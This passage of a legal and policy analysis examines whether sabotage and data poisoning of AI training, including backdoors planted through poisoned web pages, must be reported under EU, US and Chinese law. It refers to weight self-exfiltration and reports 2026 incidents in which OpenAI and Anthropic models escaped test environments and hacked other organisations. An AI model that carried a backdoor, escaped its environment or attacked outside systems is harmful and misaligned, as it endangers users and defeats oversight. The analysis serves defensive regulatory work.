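The Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. The first is providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The second is providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The largest K2 model, trained with up to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, could therefore be covered in Europe but not in California.

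| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Reports go to | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | "Without undue delay" |
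| Start date | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

Incident reporting for high-risk systems starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. But it does postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 appears to bind no one. A system already on the market when they start stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

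For general-purpose models, the duty is already in force. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness.

According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 73*, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. A company that quickly retrained a poisoned model to remove the backdoor could break this rule. It could still take the system offline, which would protect users without destroying evidence.

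Under Article 73, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A death caused by a device whose AI was trained on poisoned data would instead go through the medical device reporting system, where officials may be less likely to ask about the training data.

### Is sabotage a "serious cybersecurity breach"?

The Act sets no fixed deadline for developers of general-purpose models, but a voluntary code does. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply with Article 55. Developers who have not signed it must show they comply by other means. The Code's deadlines closely follow those in Article 73, with one addition.

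| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of laws protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

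Under the Code, the period for filing the initial report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a developer took nine months to trace a series of thefts to a backdoor in its coding agent, the period would start at the end of those nine months. A developer must report even if it only suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood". After the initial report, it must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

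The five-day category covers a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". A backdoored model that broke into customers' systems would clearly qualify, but it is harder to say whether sabotage or poisoning during training would.

The category can cover more than theft, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is not exhaustive. The glossary also defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights or "associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opened the stored weights to replace them with a tampered checkpoint might meet that definition without taking a copy.

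Being the target of a breach must count as "involvement" of the model under the Code, because the Code lists theft of the weights, in which the model does nothing. A developer could object that the Code requires a report only if the model's involvement led to the breach, whereas in sabotage the breach comes before the damage to the model. This objection is not very convincing, because the breach also comes first when an outsider steals the weights.

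The definition of a serious incident is a bigger obstacle. The Act's definitions take priority over the Code's, and its definition of a serious incident lists four harms, none of which is a cybersecurity breach. On a strict reading, the Code's five-day category only shortens the deadline for breaches that also cause one of those harms. A developer might then have to report a ruined training run only if the lost weights counted as serious harm to property, and no EU authority or court seems to have decided whether they do.

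The Code's other requirements seem to be written mainly for harm done by a model. For example, the full report has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, but a sabotaged training run may not have produced any. The Code also names sabotage in an appendix on security, so its absence from the reporting deadlines was probably deliberate.

The Code can be read as making tampering a reportable breach, but it does not clearly require reporting. The case for reporting is strongest when an intruder has altered the weights of a model that people use or soon will. It is weaker when an employee with a valid login does the tampering, because the employee may not be an "unauthorised actor", although the list is open-ended and might still cover this. As with California's clause on altered weights, the case is weakest when the developer's own crawler picks up a poisoned web page. Stopping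 a colleague's training jobs a few times would probably not be "serious".

Official guidance has not settled whether developers must report sabotage or data poisoning of training runs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a form released in November 2025 for general-purpose models, but the form's fields follow the Code. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

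### Security duties that do not depend on harm

The Act deals with tampering more directly in its security rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The rule on pre-trained components covers a company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded checkpoint. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which arguably excludes employees, but its sentence on poisoning has no such limit. The Omnibus postponed Article 15 to the same 2027 and 2028 dates. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the requirements that the two laws share.

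Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not mention poisoning, but a developer that let every engineer overwrite checkpoints without leaving a record could be in breach even if nobody had tampered with them. A skilled saboteur might still succeed against a developer that had complied.

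The Code is more specific, requiring signatories to plan for insider threats, including disgruntled employees and AI models. They must carry out background checks on staff who could get access to unreleased weights, and reduce the risk of sabotage by checking training data for signs of tampering. Samwald and colleagues also suggest reviewing training data for poisoning as one of several possible methods a developer could use to assess its model's risks.

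The former ByteDance interns mostly allege that software was altered and processes were killed, and checking the data would have done little against either. The Code's general controls on access and software might have helped more, but the data check is the only measure it lists specifically against sabotage of training.

The Code's security commitment also has a large exemption, which covers any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but much less sense for sabotage, because a poisoned model endangers its customers however good the free alternatives are. The developer of an exempt model must still meet the Act's own requirement of adequate protection.

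Signatories may also have to tell the AI Office about a dormant backdoor through a Model Report, rather than an incident report. The Model Report explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they normally have to submit it by the time they release the model. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and the Code gives near misses as an example. A backdoor that unlocked help with biological weapons would surely require an update, but one that produced gibberish probably would not.

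This requirement suits tampering better than the incident rules do, because it depends on how dangerous the backdoor is rather than on whether anyone has used it. But it is slower, because the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to send it.

### Tampering before release

Most sabotage and poisoning happens before a model is released, and the Act may not apply that early. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Under these provisions alone, no training run for a new model would be covered.

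Other parts of the law, however, suggest that developers' duties begin before a model's release. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Under Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The Code's commitment to report serious incidents covers the entire lifecycle. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen long before release.

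In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research offers a way to reconcile these provisions. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model from the question of what a developer must do before releasing a covered model. On this reading, putting a model on the market would bring it under the Act, and the developer's duties would then extend back over its development.

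Suppose a saboteur ruins a training run in March. If the developer abandons the model, the Act probably never applies to it, and there is nothing to report. If the developer repairs the damage and releases the model in September, the Commission could ask whether its security in March was adequate. The developer cannot know in March which will happen, so it is safest to assume that the duties apply from the start of pretraining. The Commission's guidelines also treat the model's lifecycle as beginning then. An abandoned run could still matter if the same weak controls protected other models the developer released.

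The Act can apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. A backdoor in a large developer's own coding agent could therefore be covered before any customer had used the agent, at least if the developer used the agent in the EU.

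A separate exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption a complicated question, and treats whether the Act applies to internal use as unsettled. A developer would not qualify for the exemption by calling its work a research project if it also meant to turn the model into a product.

The Commission is already testing how far it can investigate what happens before a model's release. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover pre-release model tests because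 of its research exemption.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the opposite, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal investigation could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

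The Commission has made inquiries despite the exemption, but that does not mean it would win in court. Its case is also easier than it would be for most sabotage, because the escaped models harmed outside organisations, while a ruined training run usually harms only the developer. If the Commission's argument succeeds, it could also use it to punish a developer for failing to protect a training run before release, but the sabotage itself would still not be a serious incident that the developer had to report.

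## Cybersecurity disclosure rules applied to tampered training

Cybersecurity laws suit tampering better than the AI laws in one respect, because most cover damage to data and systems even if no one gets hurt. But some apply only to personal data, others only to certain industries, and most only to incidents above a certain size. Whether tampered training must be reported usually depends more on these limits than on whether the attacker broke in.

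Two hypothetical cases help test each rule. In both, the developer is listed on a US stock exchange, operates in Europe and China, and sells one model both as an online service and inside a coding tool that customers install. In the insider case, an engineer whose job includes editing the training code misuses that access to change it secretly, and the model comes out worse than it should have. In the poisoned-page case, a stranger who never logs in to the developer's systems publishes pages on their own website. The developer's crawler collects the pages, and the model acquires a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

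| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Insider | Poisoned page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule (US) | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, if material | Probably, if material |
| CIRCIA (US, final rule pending) | Many companies in critical infrastructure sectors | Substantial actual harm to systems or operations | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Yes, if the harm is substantial | Doubtful |
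| State breach laws (US) | Most businesses that hold residents' personal information | Someone obtains that information without authority | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | Residents, and often state officials | No | No |
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations that control the use of personal data | Security breach affecting personal data, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Only if it altered personal data | Probably not |
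| NIS2 (EU) | Companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a report | National authority or response team | Probably, if the service counts as cloud computing | Arguably, on the same condition |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Severe incident affecting a product's security, or an exploited vulnerability | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a report | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Only if the product becomes less secure | Probably, if the backdoor can run malicious code |
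| Incident-reporting measures (China) | Network operators | "Relatively major" incident, such as a direct loss above 5 million yuan | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office, or the sector regulator and police | Yes, if the loss is large enough | Only if the loss or threat is large enough |

The entries for the two cases are matters of judgement, because no regulator or court seems to have applied any of these rules to a poisoned training run.

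### Unauthorised without a break-in

The engineer had a valid login and permission to edit the code, which can matter a great deal in criminal law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, an engineer who opens code their job allows them to open may not have committed unauthorised access.

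However, the same statute separately punishes people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT worker who had used his ordinary access to delete his employer's backups and disable its alerts. He argued that his job allowed him to delete files, but the court found that it did not allow this kind of damage.

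Most disclosure rules follow the second approach. The SEC's definition covers an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The engineer's change easily meets this definition. State breach laws are the main exception, because they usually apply only when someone obtains information without authority.

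The poisoned page is harder to classify, as it was under NIST's definition, because publishing it may have been lawful. But the change to the weights happened on the developer's own machines, without its approval. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2023, it explained that an accident can be an unauthorised occurrence even without confirmed malicious activity. If exposing customer records by mistake counts as a cybersecurity incident, a company has only a weak argument that unknowingly training a backdoor into its model does not.

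CIRCIA gives the developer a better argument. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) define a cyber incident as something that actually jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", and a stranger needs no special authority to put text on their own website. The draft separately defines a "cybersecurity threat" to exclude actions protected by the First Amendment and mere violations of a consumer product's terms of service. That definition does not determine which incidents companies must report, but it suggests lawmakers did not want to treat offensive or unwelcome speech as an attack. An activist's corrupted essays might qualify as protected speech, but a page written to make coding agents hand over control of people's computers would be much harder to defend.

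### What investors must be told

Public companies in the United States disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, a notice of important events. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the deadline is four business days after the company determines the incident is material. The company has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and actual or reasonably likely impact.

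The deadline runs from the developer's decision that the incident is material, not from its discovery, which helps a developer that finds altered code but does not yet know what the code did to the model. The developer must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response if disclosed, so it would not have to publish a backdoor's trigger. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, as it might if a foreign intelligence service had planted a backdoor that still worked.

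Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court has told companies to weigh the probability against the size of the effect. The SEC expects companies to consider damage to their reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships as well as the immediate cost.

Suppose a developer makes $4 billion in annual profit on $40 billion in revenue, $24 billion of which comes from its flagship model. The engineer's altered code spoils three weeks of training on 50,000 GPUs, at $2 per GPU-hour. The developer does not notice, releases the weakened model, and loses 5% of the flagship's revenue to better competitors over the following year. Each lost dollar of revenue reduces profit by 60 cents. For comparison, the table also includes a dormant backdoor with a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion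 loss.

| Effect | Calculation | Amount | Share of annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing | 50,000 × 504 hours × $2 | $50 million | 1.3% |
| A quietly weaker flagship model | 5% × $24 billion × 0.6 | $720 million | 18% |
| A dormant backdoor | 2% × $10 billion | $200 million | 5% |

The wasted computing alone would probably not be material, but the weaker model almost certainly would be, so a developer that counted only the GPU bill would reach the wrong answer. Whether the backdoor is material is less clear. Accountants often use 5% as a starting point when they judge errors in a company's accounts, but the SEC's staff have warned since 1999 against relying on a percentage alone. The $200 million is also an average. The backdoor would probably cost very little, but it might cost two and a half years' profit, and many investors would want to know about that risk.

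The calculation for the weaker model depends on the 5%, which the developer is unlikely to know without an untampered copy for comparison. It might see disappointing sales and never connect them with the altered code. If it finds the code first, it has to estimate future sales.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. The same $720 million would be 0.7% of profit at a company earning $100 billion a year. A specialised AI developer might therefore have to disclose sabotage that a large technology company could leave undisclosed, even if the two models were equally dangerous to their users. Investors in the larger company might still care if they were counting on its AI business for future growth.

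Several leading developers, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, are public companies or part of one. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and it will also have to file these notices once its registration takes effect and it becomes a reporting company. Even before then, its offering documents must include any material facts needed to avoid misleading investors. Because most of Anthropic's business depends on one family of models, damage to those models is more likely to be material for it than for a company with large advertising or software businesses.

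Companies can also voluntarily disclose incidents that are not material, under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05, which is mandatory for material incidents. A developer could use Item 8.01 to disclose sabotage of a research project, though it would have little incentive to.

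A company that doesn't disclose tampering can still break other rules through what it says about the model. Securities law forbids materially misleading statements, so a company that knew its flagship model had been damaged could not safely tell investors that training had gone as planned. Warning that somebody "could" tamper with its models might also mislead them. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw in Google's social network, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

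The SEC may repeal the mandatory 8-K notice. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) describes uncertainty over the rules after the SEC gained a new chair and a Republican-appointed majority. In April 2026 five banking and financial associations asked the SEC to repeal the notice requirement. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that companies can disclose material incidents well enough through Item 8.01 and their regular reports. A joint petition on the SEC's website also asks the SEC to repeal the equivalent requirement for foreign companies. The SEC does not appear to have granted either request. If it did, a developer would still have to avoid misleading investors but would no longer have a fixed deadline for disclosing an incident.

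### CIRCIA and actual harm

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, became law in 2022, but the rule it depends on is not yet fully in effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

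The final rule may differ from the proposal. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. CISA held more public meetings in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats them as a possible guide to the changes.

The proposal would probably require most large AI developers to report. It covers companies in critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the official size limit for a small business. It also covers smaller companies in those sectors if they meet other criteria, such as knowingly supplying software or services to the federal government.

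A covered company would have to report an incident that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects the safety of its operations, or disrupts its business. The insider case could meet the first condition because the engineer corrupted the developer's most important product. It might also meet the third if the developer had to withdraw the model. Killing a colleague's computing job a few times would probably not be enough, since CISA lists minor disruptions and brief downtime among the incidents that companies would probably not have to report.

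The backdoor from the poisoned page has not caused any disruption yet. CIRCIA defines an incident more narrowly than NIST, whose definition includes imminent danger. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually," jeopardises information or systems. The developer could argue that an unused backdoor is only a potential danger, but the weights have already changed, so their integrity is arguably already lost. The developer would then have to decide whether a change that leaves the model working normally for almost everyone is a "substantial" loss.

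In one of CISA's examples, a tampered software update that gives someone unauthorised access to a company's systems would probably be reportable, even if nobody is known to have stolen anything. A developer that installed the malicious LiteLLM package could be in that position. The developer's own software also fetches a poisoned page automatically, but the page does not give whoever poisoned it access to the developer's systems. In another CISA example, malicious software that an antivirus program quarantines would probably not be reportable. By analogy, neither would a poisoned page that a data filter removed.

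Another example better supports reporting a dormant backdoor. CISA would probably require a report of an incident that "significantly increases the potential" for a hazardous chemical to escape, even if none has escaped. It evidently counts the loss of safety as an actual effect. A water company that used a poisoned model to help control its treatment plant might therefore have to report the backdoor before anyone triggered it. For the model's developer, the same backdoor would be less likely to meet the definition, unless the developer's own operations had become unsafe.

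If an attacker threatened to use a backdoor to disrupt the developer's systems and the developer paid to prevent it, the proposal would require the developer to report the payment within 24 hours, even if the backdoor itself was not a reportable incident. If the developer refused to pay and the attacker did nothing, the threat alone would not be reportable.

CISA already accepts voluntary reports and announced a new form for them on 9 November 2026. The form has a category for insider threats, which fits the engineer's case. According to Mascellino, the other categories are malware, social engineering and hacking techniques, and none of them describes a poisoned web page well. The form's questions about attackers' behaviour use ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks, but MITRE lists poisoned training data in ATLAS, its AI catalogue. A developer could still explain the poisoning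 in words, but CISA would find it harder to connect developers' reports if each described the attack differently.

### Rules about personal information

Every US state has a data breach law, but these laws protect people whose information has been stolen or exposed. California's applies when somebody acquires computerised data without authority and compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. Tampering that damages integrity is therefore not covered unless somebody has also acquired the data. New York's law also covers unauthorised access, but it too is limited to certain kinds of private information, such as Social Security numbers and account details.

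Neither case meets these conditions. The engineer changed code, and the stranger received nothing from the developer. If an intruder copied a fine-tuning dataset containing customers' account details before altering it, the developer would have to notify those customers within 30 days in both California and New York. The notice would cover the copied details but would not have to mention that the intruder had also poisoned the data.

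The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader definition, under which a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Altering the data is enough, even if nobody steals or reads it. If an insider changed the diagnoses in patient records that a hospital was using to fine-tune a model, that would be a breach even if the insider was allowed to open the records. The hospital would have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the change was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It would also have to tell the patients if the risk was high.

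The engineer in the insider case altered code and weights, which are personal data only if they contain information about identifiable people. Language models can memorise such information. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each model separately. If the weights count as personal data, altering them could be a breach. But a slightly worse coding model poses little risk to the people mentioned in its training data, so the developer would probably only have to record the breach internally.

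A poisoned page is even less likely to cause a personal data breach. Suppose it contains lies about a real person, and the model learns to repeat them. The developer may be breaking the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but the statements were already false when the developer collected the page, so no security failure altered correct data that the developer held.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that organizations would have to report only high-risk breaches to the authorities, which would make even fewer cases of tampering reportable. The proposal would also extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours. It is separate from the AI amendment that took effect in July 2026 and does not appear to have become law.

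### Europe's rules for services and products

Of the disclosure rules, NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, depends least on whether the attacker had permission. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on networks. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks and does not mention permission, so altered training code and a poisoned web page can both fit it.

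It is harder to determine whether NIS2 covers the developer. The directive applies to listed sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. AI development is not listed, but cloud computing is, and a large company that rents out access to a model on its own servers could well count as a cloud provider. A laboratory that only publishes weights for download probably would not.

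A 2024 EU regulation specifies which incidents are significant enough for cloud providers to report. One criterion is that a suspected malicious act has compromised the integrity of data related to the service. If model weights count as such data, which seems reasonable, this criterion would cover the engineer's sabotage of a model that customers use. It would arguably also cover the poisoned page, because the stranger acted maliciously even though they didn't break in.

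Another criterion is an actual or possible direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would use about €500,000 of computing in a little over a day. A cloud provider might therefore have to report the sabotage of a research run that never became a product, which hardly any of the AI laws would require. The definition of an incident covers stored and processed data as well as services, although the provider could object that the rule is meant to protect services, not research.

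The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month after that. The early warning states whether the provider suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but the provider does not have to prove it. This suits cases of altered training code, which can look like an ordinary bug for weeks.

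The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software that customers install. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security, including for products already on the market. According to the law's preamble, these include incidents in the manufacturer's development or production process that could increase the risk to users.

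The definition of a severe incident fits a poisoned coding tool quite well. An incident counts as severe if it is "capable of" leading to malicious code running in the product or on a user's system, even if nobody has used the backdoor. An agent that gives an attacker control of the machine, like those Hu and colleagues trained, should qualify. It makes little difference whether the poison came from an employee or a website, except that the developer could argue that routine training on a bad page was not an "incident".

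A backdoor that produces gibberish is less likely to qualify, unless it could disable an important function. A model that is worse at its job almost certainly doesn't qualify. The engineer's sabotage might be reportable to investors because it hurts sales, but not under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it does not make the coding tool less secure. If the engineer's change made the model write vulnerable code more often, the answer would be less clear, since the flaws would appear in the customer's software and not in the tool.

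The developer sends its report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The deadlines are similar to those in NIS2. Manufacturers also have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, which would include a backdoor in the tool once someone had used that backdoor against a customer. The Act separately requires them to warn the product's users. A model sold purely as an online service usually falls outside the Act, but the servers behind an installed tool can count as part of the product if the tool needs them to work.

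### China's severity thresholds

China's current measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators, which include almost any company that runs a network or provides services through one in China. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, an incident must harm networks, systems, data or applications and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. It may result from human causes, attacks, vulnerabilities, faults or events beyond anyone's control.

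The definition therefore does not require unauthorised access. An engineer who spoils a training run counts as a human cause, and a data pipeline that accepts poisoned pages could count as vulnerable. A small research project might still fall outside the definition because its failure would have no noticeable effect beyond the company.

Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) describes four levels of incident severity. Operators must report incidents in the top three. An incident can reach these levels through disruption, the loss of important or personal data, threats to national security and the public interest, or direct economic loss.

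| Level | Direct economic loss | Personal information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million yuan | Over 100 million people |
| Major | Over 20 million yuan | Over 10 million people |
| Relatively major | Over 5 million yuan | Over 1 million people |
| Ordinary | Below these thresholds | Below these thresholds |

For the insider case, the economic loss threshold is the easiest to meet. ByteDance's claim of 8 million yuan would have exceeded the 5 million yuan threshold if it reflected direct losses, but the sabotage happened more than a year before the measures took effect. The $50 million of wasted computing in the invented example would be well above the threshold for a "particularly major" incident. The $720 million in lost sales might not count, because it is an indirect loss. How China's rule applies could therefore depend on the computing cost, which was the least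 important figure for American investors.

The poisoned page might cause no direct loss until the developer has to withdraw or retrain the model. A backdoor could instead count as a "relatively serious" threat to national security or the public interest, especially if government agencies used the model. The operator would have to decide quickly whether it did.

Most operators must report to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. Four hours is far too short to work out what an altered training program did. However, according to China Law Library's English translation of the measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator that cannot yet assess the cause or likely effects can first report basic facts, then add the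 rest within 24 hours. It must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police. Under the interpretation of Article 286 described earlier, a loss of 50,000 yuan can make sabotage an especially serious crime, but the economic threshold for a "relatively major" incident is 5 million yuan. The measures list the duty to report crimes alongside the rules for those larger incidents, which leaves unclear whether the duty also applies to smaller ones. If it does, a company in ByteDance's position would have less freedom to treat the matter as a private dispute.

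The measures also require operators to make their security and maintenance contractors report incidents to them. Companies that write or label training data are normally neither, so a developer that wants them to report incidents has to require it in their contracts.

### Whether tampering needs its own duty

The main argument for a separate duty is that existing duties cover tampering only by accident. Reporting under an investor rule depends on the danger to the company's value, and reporting under a breach law depends on what happened to personal information. Neither depends on whether someone has changed what a widely used model will do. A backdoor could therefore be reportable in Europe if the model runs inside a coding tool, but not if the same model is available only through a website.

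With a separate duty, other developers who may have collected the same poisoned page would also get a warning, even if the first developer lost no money. CISA makes a similar argument for cyber incidents in general. It wants reports of unsophisticated and familiar attacks as well as new ones so it can warn other potential victims.

Companies have good reasons to resist another disclosure rule. According to freewritings.law, financial associations object that the SEC's annual cybersecurity disclosures place too much weight on one risk by giving it its own detailed requirement. The same objection would apply to a special disclosure for tampered models, perhaps more strongly, because it would single out one kind of cyberattack. A company dealing with an attack may already have to prepare an SEC filing, several European reports and a Chinese report due within four hours.

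Poisoning would also be difficult to define, because the web is full of text that people wrote to influence search engines, readers and now AI models. A duty to report every manipulative page would produce more reports than CISA could handle.

The objection about investors is strongest against public disclosure. Shareholders do not need to hear about every sabotaged experiment, and announcing a live backdoor could help other attackers. The objection is much weaker against confidential reports to a security agency, limited to cases where the developer has confirmed that somebody deliberately changed a model's behaviour. That limit would also exclude most manipulative web pages, because developers could rarely show that a particular page changed the model.

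Such a duty would not necessarily require a new law for AI. The US government's Cyber Incident Reporting Council has recommended a model definition that, while a company is still investigating, covers incidents that "could reasonably lead to" serious effects. This would suit a newly discovered backdoor, whose effects may take months to establish. CISA left that wording out of its CIRCIA proposal because it reads the statute as requiring actual effects, so Congress would probably have to amend CIRCIA before CISA could adopt it. The amended law would still cover only companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and it would need to say that changing a model through its training data counts as an incident even when the attacker was entitled to publish the page containing the poisoned data.

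## Whether a backdoor counts when it is planted, found or triggered

A backdoor can sit in a model for months before the developer finds it, and an attacker may trigger it before or after that, or never. A reporting law has to specify whether the incident is the planting, discovery or triggering of the backdoor, and which of these starts the reporting deadline. These can be different events, just as a burglary happens on the night of the break-in but nobody expects owners who are away to report it before they get home.

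Reporting forms often leave an incident's date unclear. A report under SB 53 must give "the date of the critical safety incident", but the law does not specify how to choose it when the cause and the injury are months apart. The European Commission's template for general-purpose models has separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template does not define these terms, so the end could be the day the developer repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

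### Two backdoors in ordinary software

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. In March 2024 a software engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins to a test system took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) attributes the delay to malicious code in the two latest versions of the tool. Freund first alerted Debian, a Linux distributor, and then the other distributors, one of which told CISA. He did not tell the XZ project, because one of its contributors seemed to be responsible.

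Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* reported that the main Debian and Red Hat releases were still weeks away from including the XZ Utils backdoor, but Red Hat gave it the highest possible severity score. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised people to return to an older version, look for malicious activity and report any they found. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor in an attack.

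Attackers whom the US government identifies as Russian foreign intelligence put a backdoor in Orion, a network-monitoring product made by the US software company SolarWinds. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the attackers' first test of inserting code to October 2019 and the backdoor itself to 20 February 2020. The attackers removed it from the company's systems in June, but SolarWinds did not learn of it until 12 December. The company had earlier investigated two customers' reports that may have been connected to the backdoor, but did not recognise the cause.

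On 13 December, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered federal agencies to disconnect affected versions of Orion. Agencies that had the malicious file were required to report it as an incident by noon the next day, whether or not the attackers had used it. Later guidance sorted networks into three groups: those that had never run an affected version, those where the backdoor had at most sent its first signal to the attackers, and those where the attackers had gone further.

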